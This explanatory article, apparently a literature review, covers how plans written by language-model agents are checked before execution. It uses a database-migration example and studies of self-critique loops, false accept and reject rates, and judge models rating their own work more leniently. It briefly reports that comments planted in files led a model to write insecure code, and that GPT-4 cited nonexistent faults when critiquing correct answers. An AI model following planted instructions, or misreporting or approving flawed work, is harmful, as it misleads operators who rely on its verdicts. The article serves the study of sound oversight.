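# Independent verification of plans made by language-model agents

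## Plans, planners and what a check must establish

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent given a large task usually writes a plan first. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a set of subtasks with an order, meant to take a starting situation to a goal. A plan that divides a task into subtasks and states which depend on which is called a task decomposition. Because the agent's later steps follow the plan, a mistake in the plan causes harm even if the agent carries out every step perfectly.

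The planner is the language model or agent that writes the plan, and the executor is the agent that carries it out. A verifier can accept or reject the plan before anyone acts on it. Some verifiers are program checkers, which apply fixed rules without using a language model to reach the verdict. Others are model judges, which are language models themselves. In simple agents, one model often fills all three roles. It is useful to check a plan before execution because a sent email can't be taken back, and restoring a damaged database is much harder than reading a list of five steps.

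### A plan to move a database

Suppose a company wants to move its order records from an old database to a new one. Its web shop adds and changes records all day, and each addition or change is called a "write". The agent can choose from five actions.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop writes | Writes are on | Writes are off |
| Copy the records | Writes are off | A copy exists |
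| Compare the copy with the original | A copy exists | The comparison is done |
| Switch the shop to the new database | The comparison is done | The shop is switched |
| Restart writes | The shop is switched | Writes are on |

A precondition is what must be true before the agent can take an action, and an effect is what the action changes. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to write this down, in which a situation is a list of facts and each action adds some facts and deletes others. In our example, the only fact on the list at the start is "writes are on", and the action of stopping writes deletes it. The goal is "switched, writes on". A verifier checks a plan against the specification, which is the written statement of the starting situation, actions, goal and any further constraints.

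The correct plan is stop, copy, compare, switch, restart. A planner that proposes stop, copy, restart, compare, switch can lose orders, even though its plan looks plausible. The plan uses the same five actions, ends with the shop switched and writes on, and lets customers order again as soon as the copying is over. But every order placed after the early restart goes into the old database, which has already been copied. The comparison may reveal some of these orders, which helps only if someone acts on it. Orders that arrive between the comparison and the switch go missing regardless, because after the switch the shop reads only the new database.

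### Why the same request yields different plans

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible option, draws one and adds it to the text. Suppose that after "stop, copy" a model gives "compare" a probability of 0.9 and "restart" 0.1 (invented figures). In about one request in ten, the plan will then restart before comparing. Because the model continues from what it has already written, it will complete the faulty plan in fluent text.

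Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature", but hosted models still give varying answers at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one the model picks.

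An agent given the same task several times may take different actions each time. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-type tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, with simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same call. For three OpenAI models, the ten runs produced 1.6 different sequences of tools on average; for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, they produced 3.3. Sixty per cent of the divergences began within the first two steps. Models were right 90% of the time where they kept to much the same sequence, and 61% where the sequence varied more. These agents picked their actions one by one instead of writing a whole plan first, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current planners. Even so, a good plan for the database move yesterday is no reason to skip checking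 today's.

### Well formed, valid, wanted

"Is this plan all right?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

The easiest check is whether the plan is well formed, meaning that a checker can read it as a list of known actions on known objects. "Migrate everything carefully" fails this check, as does a step that names a database the company doesn't have. Both plans for the order records pass.

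A check must next establish whether the executor can take every step and whether the last step leaves it at the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition. Let *s*₀ be the starting situation, *G* the set of situations that satisfy the goal, and γ(*s*, *a*) the situation that results from taking action *a* in situation *s*. If the preconditions of *a* do not hold in *s*, γ(*s*, *a*) is undefined. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is executable if every *s*ₜ = γ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ) is defined, and valid if it is executable and *s*ₙ is in *G*.

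The flawed plan fails this check at step three, regardless of what the remaining steps would have achieved. Stopping writes is possible because writes are on, and copying is then possible because writes are off. The situation is now "writes off, copy exists", but the third action, restart, needs "switched", which is not on the list. A checker that skipped the preconditions and looked only at the end would find "switched, writes on" and pass the plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues warn that a run can reach its goal after an illegal step, and that an evaluation that records only outcomes will count it as a success.

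Their experiments also show where the errors sat, at least in older models. They tested four models without built-in reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, on 50 tasks in five domains, ten of the tasks unsolvable. Only about 1% of the plans written for the solvable tasks were malformed. Depending on how the researchers prompted the models, 46 to 64% contained a step whose preconditions did not hold, and such plans made up 89% of the failures. So a check of format alone would have caught almost nothing. (Nor did the models often notice when no plan could work. In 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, a third of them made step by step by agents, they correctly said so 32 times.)

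Comparing a plan with its specification cannot show whether the specification matches what the person wanted. Suppose the table above omitted the requirement that the switch happen before writes restart. Every step of the flawed plan would then be possible and the goal would hold at the end, so the plan would be valid by the definition just given. The company would still lose orders because of the error in the table.

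A specification can also be too strict. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, define a specification as the conditions a plan must meet, and point out that people write theirs before they have seen any options. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 and not think to mention that they would accept one rated 3.3 if meals there averaged under $30. The researchers built 88 travel tasks around such trade-offs, each with a simulated user whose hidden preferences determined which plans were acceptable. A planner working from the original request delivered an acceptable plan in 12% of the tasks. When the one missing trade-off was added to the request, the same planner delivered an acceptable plan in 55%.

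The researchers kept only tasks in which a worthwhile trade-off existed, and their simulated user accepted only plans about as good as the best one the original request allowed, so the 12% is not an estimate for travel requests in general. Still, the preferences seem realistic enough. In a study with 20 human participants, a majority sided with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. The original specifications admitted less than 1% of what the users would have accepted, with each plan weighted by its distance from the borderline. A verifier that enforced those requests to the letter would have been correct by its own standard but rejected nearly every plan the user would have liked.

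### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A sound verifier never accepts a plan that violates the specification. The checker that looks only at the final situation is not sound, since it accepts the early restart. One that checks each step's preconditions in order is sound, provided its program has no bugs. Soundness is relative to the specification, so a sound verifier that uses the incomplete table will accept the flawed plan.

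Soundness is also easy to achieve on its own, since a verifier that rejects every plan is perfectly sound. Describing a verifier's errors takes two numbers. A false accept is accepting a flawed plan, such as the one with the early restart, and a false reject is rejecting a correct one, such as stop, copy, compare, switch, restart. The false accept rate is a share of the flawed plans, and the false reject rate is a share of the correct ones. If a verifier accepts 5 of 20 flawed plans and rejects 8 of 80 correct ones, its false accept rate is 25% and its false reject rate is 10%. Which error is worse depends on the task. For the order records, a false reject causes some delay and perhaps a second planning attempt, while a false accept loses orders.

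Independence, the degree to which the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the planner's, is harder to see from the outside. Suppose the planner restarts writes too early in one plan out of ten, and a model judge misses an early restart one time in ten. If these errors are unrelated, one plan in a hundred gets past the judge with this flaw. But both models may have learned from the same migration guides that a shop should reopen as soon as the copying is finished, and so make their errors on the same plans. The figure would then rise towards one in ten, because the judge's false accept rate, 10% on early restarts from other sources, would be close to 100% on this planner's. An error that the planner makes and the verifier reliably misses is a blind spot.

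Giving the judge a fresh context removes one source of shared error. A fresh context is a new model session that contains the task and the plan but not the conversation in which the planner wrote the plan. The judge therefore does not read the planner's argument for reopening early, though it may arrive at the same argument by itself.

### How good planners are now

This would matter less if planners rarely made mistakes, and they have improved greatly. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4, then the best model they had, on stacking three to five blocks. Only about 12% of its plans were executable and reached the goal.

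Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking up to 477 blocks, running an elevator and coordinating planetary rovers. Each model received a formal specification and had one attempt, without tools. For comparison, they ran three classical planners, which are search programs without a language model, for up to 30 minutes per task. They also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, so that a model could not use the meanings of words like "truck" or "drive".

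| Planner | Tasks solved, normal names (of 360) | Tasks solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best language model beat the best classical planner, and did only slightly worse when the names were made meaningless. Its performance varied by domain. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in the rovers domain, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

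Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and left 115 unsolved. A classical planner is sound by construction, so when it fails, it returns no plan. A language model has no such guarantee and can return a complete, tidy plan that doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues therefore checked every model-written plan with VAL, a standard validation program, and counted only those that passed. This means the score of 245 is for Gemini 3.1 Pro combined with a sound verifier.

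The failures also don't begin at a known task size. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro gather and stack increasing numbers of target blocks. The classical planners ran into trouble at about 25 blocks. Gemini 3 Pro still solved tasks with over 100, but as the tasks grew it reached a range where it would solve one and fail the next. Someone with a single plan from that range can't tell from the task's difficulty whether the plan works.

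The newest models make no errors on some puzzles. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven models 320 sliding-tile boards three times each, in a new session each time and without tools. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced 960 plans, all of which were legal and reached the goal. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 802, while 142 of its plans were legal but did not reach the goal and 16 contained an illegal move. Illegal moves were the more common failure in older models, but the puzzle explains part of the difference because most moves on a sliding board are legal.

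The prompt behind the perfect scores asked for a *shortest* solution, but only 27% of Astra's plans were as short as possible, compared with 24% of Fable's and 10% of Opus's. Astra was right 960 times if the verifier's specification accepts any valid plan, but only about 256 times if it requires a shortest one.

All the rules of a sliding puzzle can also be stated in a few lines, which is seldom true of real work. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests planner agents on realistic phone tasks, reports a top score of 77%, for GPT-6 Astra, and scores below 70% for nine of 14 models. The same model ranked first on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), where it resolved 37 of 77 long command-line tasks. These scores reflect both bad plans and bad execution, so they don't measure how often plans are flawed.

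*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) comes closer to one, for smaller models calling software tools. After one chance at repair, 23% of planning turns with the open model gpt-oss-20b and 4% with GPT-5 mini still ended in an invalid plan. Some plans that passed validation also went wrong, because they changed things in the wrong order or took unnecessary steps. A plan that restarted writes too early would pass in the same way if the checker's table left out the precondition.

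## Can a language model check its own plan?

The planner is the easiest verifier to use, since an operator who can ask a model for a plan can also ask it whether the plan works. Researchers have disagreed about how useful its answer is. A study of GPT-4 found that self-checking made results worse in three of four kinds of task, while a later study at Google DeepMind found that self-checking nearly matched a perfect verifier. The two teams asked for the check in very different ways.

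### Why checking might be easier than planning

Checking a finished plan takes less computation than searching for one. A planner that uses each of the five actions in the database move once can order them in 120 ways, only one of which the table allows. A verifier checks a single order by comparing each of the five steps with its preconditions, then the final situation with the goal.

The gap between finding a solution and checking one grows quickly with the size of the task. In *graph colouring*, the solver must give every point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) gives an example with 14 points, 17 connections and three colours. This network has 4,782,969 possible colourings, but a program can check any one of them by looking at 17 connections.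 Such problems belong to the class NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows fairly slowly as the problem gets bigger.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the usual finding that language models verify answers more easily than they generate them. Many methods for improving models' answers depend on this gap, and the paper names some, such as drawing many answers and letting a verifier pick one. It also cites an exception, a study in which models were better at writing the expected result of a software test than at judging which expected results were correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that research on self-correction mostly assumes the gap without testing it.

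Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, objects that the computational argument applies only to programs that carry out the comparisons, and a language model might not. He argues that it produces both plans and verdicts by "approximate retrieval", rebuilding likely text from patterns in its training data. If so, the difficulty of the underlying problem would not affect how well the model does either job, and its verdict would be a second guess from the same source as the plan. A planner that had picked up the early restart from migration guides would also accept it when checking the plan.

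Some of the evidence behind this objection is out of date. Kambhampati's group found that GPT-4's planning collapsed when they disguised the names of actions and objects, as one would expect if the model were retrieving plans. But when Corrêa and colleagues used random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks, which is hard to explain as retrieval alone. The objection doesn't depend on models only retrieving plans, though. Self-checking fails whenever the same wrong belief causes both the planner's mistake and the checker's approval, however well the model reasons otherwise.

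People who ask a chatbot "are you sure?" often do so because they have seen a mistake, and they stop asking once the answer looks right. In such conversations the human is the verifier, so they don't show whether the model can check its own work. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. He also notes that many reports of successful self-improvement concern tasks like essay writing, where no program can check whether the second version is correct. A fair test needs tasks with definite answers and no human guiding the model.

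### GPT-4 in a loop with itself

Stechly and colleagues ran such a test on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using 100 tasks in each of four domains: graph colouring, the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, a hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules under misleading names, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "put down" becomes "succumb".

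GPT-4 first proposed a solution. In a separate request, a program then sent GPT-4 the problem and the solution and asked whether the solution was correct. If GPT-4 approved, the loop ended and the solution counted as its answer. If not, the program added GPT-4's criticism to a history of all attempts and asked for a new solution, for up to 15 rounds. The checking request left out that history, so GPT-4 checked each solution in a fresh context.

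For comparison, the researchers replaced the checker with a sound verifier, an ordinary program that makes no mistakes on these tasks. In one condition, GPT-4 received the first error the program found. In another, GPT-4 received the original question up to 25 times without feedback, and the program accepted the first correct answer.

| Domain | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier, first error named | Sound verifier, 25 draws | GPT-4's false accept rate | GPT-4's false reject rate |
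|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% | 0.5% | 97.1% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% | 10.4% | 20.7% |

The error rates come from a separate test in which GPT-4 judged correct, sabotaged and random solutions, as well as some of its own.

In graph colouring, most of the harm came from GPT-4 rejecting correct colourings. Of 100 first attempts, 16 were right. At a false reject rate of 95.8%, GPT-4 would approve fewer than one of those 16, while at a false accept rate of 6.5% it would approve five or six of the 84 wrong ones. The rest would go back for another attempt, with a criticism that was often made up. When the researchers showed GPT-4 100 correct colourings, it cited a nonexistent connection in 72 of them. Later attempts were worse than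 the first, and only the answer that stood at the end of round 15 counted.

GPT-4's false accept rate in Mystery Blocksworld was only 0.5% because it rejected almost every plan, correct or not. It approved 2 of 397 flawed plans and 3 of 103 correct ones. As a result, the loop failed on the four tasks that GPT-4 had solved at the first attempt.

Self-critique did help in Blocksworld, where both error rates were moderate. GPT-4 kept most of its correct plans and got another try at many of the flawed ones. If each attempt is correct with probability 0.4, regardless of what came before, the loop ends in a given round with a correct plan with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.155) = 0.338, and with a flawed one with probability 0.6 × 0.186 = 0.112. By this rough calculation, 0.338 / 0.450, or 75%, of the tasks on which the loop ends should have a correct plan, but the actual score was 55%.

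Part of the shortfall arises because the 18.6% averages in 100 random plans, all of which GPT-4 rejected. GPT-4 approved 17 (38%) of the 45 flawed plans it had written itself and rejected 2 of its 55 correct ones. With these rates, the same calculation gives 63%. (These counts are approximate, because the breakdown by type of plan contains 49 false accepts in total, whereas the overall rate implies 64.) A self-checker has to judge the model's own plans, whose flaws are naturally subtler than those of random plans, so the 38% doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 was lenient toward its own work.

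In one run printed in the study, the goal was to have the red block on the orange one, blue on red, and yellow on blue. GPT-4's first plan contained an impossible step. GPT-4 rejected the plan for the wrong reason, saying that the blue block was on the yellow one when the plan had just put it on the red one. Two plans later, it wrongly answered "Plan is valid." Every step of that plan was possible, but the final stack, from bottom to top, was red, blue, orange and yellow, which met only one of the three goals.

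When GPT-4 checked 40 of its own plans that each contained an impossible step, it rejected 25 but never correctly named both the step and the missing precondition. A planner that used such criticism to repair its plan would be trying to fix a fault the plan doesn't have.

### What a sound verifier added

When a sound verifier checked each answer, the score could not fall below that of the first attempt, because the verifier never rejected a correct solution. The score rose substantially in three of the four domains. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and reliably recognising a good one, and that the content of the criticism mattered little.

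Feedback on errors did not improve on repeated sampling in graph colouring, but detailed feedback did in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 scored 37% when a program identified the first error and 40% when it was given the same question 15 times with no feedback. In Blocksworld, it scored 87% when the program identified the first error and 83% when the program identified every error, compared with 68% for 15 attempts without feedback. When the program reported only that the plan was wrong, the score was 60%, lower than with no feedback.

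Extra guesses helped very little without a verifier. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 scored 42% in Blocksworld, two percentage points higher than with a single attempt.

### Google DeepMind's reply

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of loop and got a much more favourable result. They used models from 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. The planning prompt contained 16 solved examples, and the model could critique and revise its plan up to ten times. The program VAL scored the final plans, but it was part of the loop only in a comparison arm, where it served as a perfect verifier.

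On 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% without critique and 85.5% with it. It solved 89.3% when it checked every plan five times and used the majority verdict, and 91.5% with the perfect verifier. The difference between these last two results is within the margin of error.

Other domains showed the same pattern, with gains of varying size. In a logistics domain, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, self-critique raised the score from 60.7% to 93.2%, compared with 95.0% for the perfect verifier. On a harder logistics set, it raised the score from 18.9% to 32.8%, compared with 38.8% for the perfect verifier. Even in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had rejected nearly every plan, self-critique with voting raised the score from 22.3% to 37.8%. The perfect verifier did no better there, so the planning limited the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o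 also gained more than 20 points each in ordinary Blocksworld, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, gained nothing.

The difference from a plain "is this plan correct?" lies in the checking prompt. It contained the formal definition of every action, with preconditions and effects, and told the model to do three things for each step of the plan:

1. look up the action and its preconditions in the definition;
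2. verify whether the preconditions hold;
3. apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The model had to give its verdict only after the last step. The researchers then tested the removal of these elements, one after another, on 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks. The removals are cumulative, so each row of the table also lacks the elements removed in the rows above it. About 56% of the plans were correct before any critique.

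| Checking prompt | Correct after the final round | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Action definitions and three-part procedure | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the action definitions | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the procedure, but with "verify each action" | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Only "verify the plan as chain-of-thought" | 57.5% | 3,400 |

"Chain-of-thought" means the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Self-critique was nearly useless with the last prompt. The largest single drop, more than ten points, came when the three-part procedure was removed.

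Each round takes two calls, one to plan and one to check, and the loop stops early only when the model approves a plan. With the weaker prompts, the loop made 3,400 calls for 1,000 tasks, an average of 1.7 rounds per task, compared with about three under the full prompt. The model was therefore approving plans sooner, and over 40% of its final plans were wrong.

False accepts remained the most frequent error even with the full procedure, and false rejects were very rare. On these larger tasks, the perfect verifier reached 92.7%, about 13 points more than a single self-check. Voting closed part of this gap. With eight worked examples of a check in the prompt, five votes raised the score from 79.7% to 84.6%. Two votes reached 84.5%, presumably because a tie counted as a rejection, so both checks had to approve the plan. This took roughly twice as many calls.

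### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the difference may be because GPT-4 was an older model. But Bohnet and colleagues also tried prompts from the earlier study on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one solved example instead of 16. When the tasks were in plain English, self-critique raised the score from 18.5% to 19.2% if the checker only filled in a fixed answer format, and from 20.3% to 29.7% if it was asked to reason step by step. The gains were larger when the tasks were in the formal notation that planning programs use. Scores rose from 40.3% to 47.3% with the fixed format and from 39.2% to 65.0% with step-by-step reasoning. For the same model, then, the benefit of self-critique ranged from less than one point to about 26, depending on how the researchers stated the tasks and asked for the check.

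Stechly and colleagues' main prompt gave GPT-4 the rules of Blocksworld and told it to reply only "Plan is valid" if the plan was valid, and otherwise to say that it was invalid and then explain why. The order matters because a model builds only on the text so far. GPT-4 had no separate reasoning phase, so it had to give its verdict before it had written down any checks.

The researchers also tested prompts that asked GPT-4 to reason first. In the Game of 24, its false accept rate fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and its false reject rate from 20.7% to 4.3%. The loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, not far below the 38% with a sound verifier, though each check needed 17 times as many output tokens. In Blocksworld, the false accept rate fell from 18.6% to 7.6%, but the false reject rate rose to 23.9%, and the loop scored 53%, about the same as before. In graph colouring, the loop's score fell from 2%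 to zero, so asking for step-by-step reasoning is evidently not enough for every task. Unlike Bohnet and colleagues' prompt, the Blocksworld prompt did not tell GPT-4 to write out the situation after each action.

There is independent evidence that this part is important. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) found that models lost track of the current state throughout their planning attempts, not just at the end. They suspect that a long text gives the model too much to attend to, and their prompting method has the model restate the situation at intervals. This method improved planning considerably, although they also changed other parts of the prompt.

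A model asked for its opinion of the database plan, "stop, copy, restart, compare, switch", can rely on what migrations usually look like. A model following the procedure has to write out the situation after the second step and check it for "shop switched", the one fact that restarting needs. It only has to compare two short lists in the text, not judge whether reopening early is safe. The procedure probably helps because it replaces one question, which the model would answer from the same patterns that produced the plan, with many small ones whose answers are in the text. This would also explain why scores fell when the researchers removed the action definitions. Without them, the model must supply the preconditions from memory, and it can repeat the mistaken belief that misled the planner.

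A self-check that doesn't track the state can fail even when it examines every action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had agents submit each proposed action to a critic, a separate call to the same model, before carrying it out. The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not query the current state. With the critic, an impossible action ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without it. The critic mainly caused delay. Rejected proposals used up the agent's call budget, so 15% of runs timed out, up from 0.6%. In 40 attempts at unsolvable tasks, agents with a critic never identified the task as unsolvable. The models were the same older ones used in the group's other tests, so the failure rates are not those of a current agent.

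### Self-checking in newer models

More recent results fit the same explanation, though they come mostly from puzzles and exam questions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer a question and then reconsider the answer without outside help. One test was SAT, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a set holds. Like a colouring, a proposed answer is easy to check, condition by condition.

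All five models improved on SAT when they reconsidered their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed a correct answer into a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases, whereas GPT-4 had discarded nearly all its correct colourings.

The second look helped less when the answer contained nothing definite to check. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. On expert-level exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% and changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Across types of reasoning task, the average gain tended to be larger when answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). Two language models rated how checkable the answers were, so this correlation is only indicative.

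Today's reasoning models can also test and revise a draft without being prompted, so the plans they deliver may already have passed a self-check. Many are still wrong. In *PlanningBench* (2026), which uses a program to score plans, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 58% of tasks at its medium reasoning setting and 63% at its highest. At the highest setting, its average score for partial success was 92%, but over a third of its plans still had at least one fault.

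### What the model's approval is worth

Both sets of experiments are consistent with the claim that self-checking works to the extent that the model follows an explicit procedure over stated rules. But a program that updates a list of facts deletes the old entry when it adds the new one, while a language model, even with the right prompt, is only likely to do so. In one check that Bohnet and colleagues print in full, Gemini 1.5 Pro goes through an eight-step plan and, after the sixth step, lists the same block as both clear and not clear. Its verdict was still right, because no later step depended on that block.

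The scores of 89.3% and 91.5% are therefore less alike than they look. Out of 1,000 tasks, the loop with the perfect verifier would deliver about 915 correct plans and report failure on the other 85, so the operator would know which tasks still needed a plan. The self-checking loop would deliver about 893 correct plans and 107 flawed ones. The model would still be rejecting some of the 107 when it ran out of rounds, but it would have approved others, and the operator could not tell those from the 893 correct plans. If the plan with the early restart were among the flawed plans it approved, the company would find out when customers asked about their missing orders.

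## What must differ between planner and verifier

A planner can approve its own flawed plan out of leniency or ignorance. A lenient model can recognise the flaw, and would point it out in someone else's plan, but lets it pass in its own. A model that mistakenly believes an early restart is safe will see nothing wrong with one in anyone's plan, and neither will a verifier with the same belief. Presenting the plan differently can reduce leniency, but it can't supply a fact that the verifier lacks.

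The table lists the ways to separate a verifier from the planner, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What differs | What this removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The request, in the same conversation | The need for the planner to notice a mistake unprompted | The planner's arguments, and the plan's place among the model's own messages |
| The context | Those arguments and that place | Statements about who wrote the plan |
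| Authorship, now hidden | The effect of such statements | Recognisable style, and everything the model has wrongly learned |
| The model | Some errors peculiar to one model | Errors that related models share |
| The model family | More of those errors | Errors common to most models |
| The evidence | Dependence on what models have learned about the case | Looking in the wrong place, or misreading the result |
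| The kind of verifier: a program | The language model's part in the verdict | Errors in the specification |

Most experiments on these separations between planner and verifier used code, exam questions, medical images or office documents. Only one experiment described below, which used robots, measured the effect of checking plans before execution, so the size of the effects in the others may not carry over to checking plans.

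### A new request in the same conversation

Without a request to check, a model may continue from its own mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open models without built-in reasoning the same wrong statement in two places. The error appeared either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. Neither version included a request to check for errors.

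Tsui then compared how often the models still reached the right answer when the error was in their own reply, *p*(own), and when it was in the user's message, *p*(user). The measure is 1 − *p*(own)/*p*(user), so a model that recovers from 28% of its own errors and 80% of the user's would score 65%. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. This is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that the models missed 64.5% of their own errors.

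Tsui planted the errors rather than using ones the models had made. This makes the comparison clean, because a model demonstrably can correct the same error when it appears to come from the user. But it also makes the gap between the two correction rates a poor guide to ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. At least that share had gone uncorrected because the models were lenient with their own work. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, though the test can't prove it.

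Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Reasoning models learn from texts that contain many such corrections, and their gap was small or negative.

Asking the planner to check its plan, even in the same conversation, can prompt a check that would otherwise not happen, but it doesn't make that check fair.

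### A fresh context

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code changes and actions taken with software tools. They kept the work the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the model saw the work in a user message in a new context. In the other conditions, it rated the work in the same reply that produced it, or in a later reply in the same conversation.

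In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for faults in real software and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests then determined which patches worked. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

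| Where GPT-5 rated its own code | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new context | 0.99 |
| In a later reply | 0.92 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 |

Ratings rose more for broken code than for working code. This leniency is especially harmful because it favours the work that a verifier should stop. In another test, comments planted in the files had led a model to write insecure code. In one setting of that test, the judge was five times as likely to approve the code change when the conversation presented it as the judge's own work.

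Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the danger of code did not consistently reduce the bias. This may be compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little trouble correcting themselves, because the two tests measure different stages of the work. A model may catch more mistakes while it is still writing and yet be too generous towards what it has finished.

The bias was also much weaker when the work shown as the judge's earlier reply was written by another model. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in that position with an AUROC of 0.99. A self-checking planner could therefore do excellently when tested on other people's flawed plans but worse on the plans it writes itself.

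Other evidence for a fresh context is less clear. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had a model look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the study reported an advantage for the fresh session, but this turned out to come from the first of three runs.

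The difference may have been so small because Song's errors were planted. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that a model is less lenient towards mistakes it didn't make. The comparison also changed more than the context, because the reviewer in the fresh session couldn't see the original request.

A second review in the *same* session did worse than the fresh one, at 21.7%, and the difference held across all three runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a related experiment in which a second round of review by the same model raised false alarms by 62%. It also reports Song's explanation that the model amplifies its earlier overconfidence and gains no new perspective.

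A verifier that starts with a fresh context still sees the planner's reasoning if the plan contains it. For example, the step "restart writes, which is safe now that the copy exists" gives the verifier the same argument that led the planner to make the mistake.

### Hidden authorship

An operator who opens a fresh context may still tell the judge who wrote the plan. This made little difference in Khullar and colleagues' tests, where a given model's average rating of insecure code typically changed by less than half a point out of ten depending on whether the prompt attributed the code to the judge, to another model or to nobody. The position of the work in the conversation had a far larger effect.

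Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether labels affect judgements of taste. To prevent judges from recognising their own prose, they had models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences, and the same ten models rated the 300 selections on a seven-point scale.

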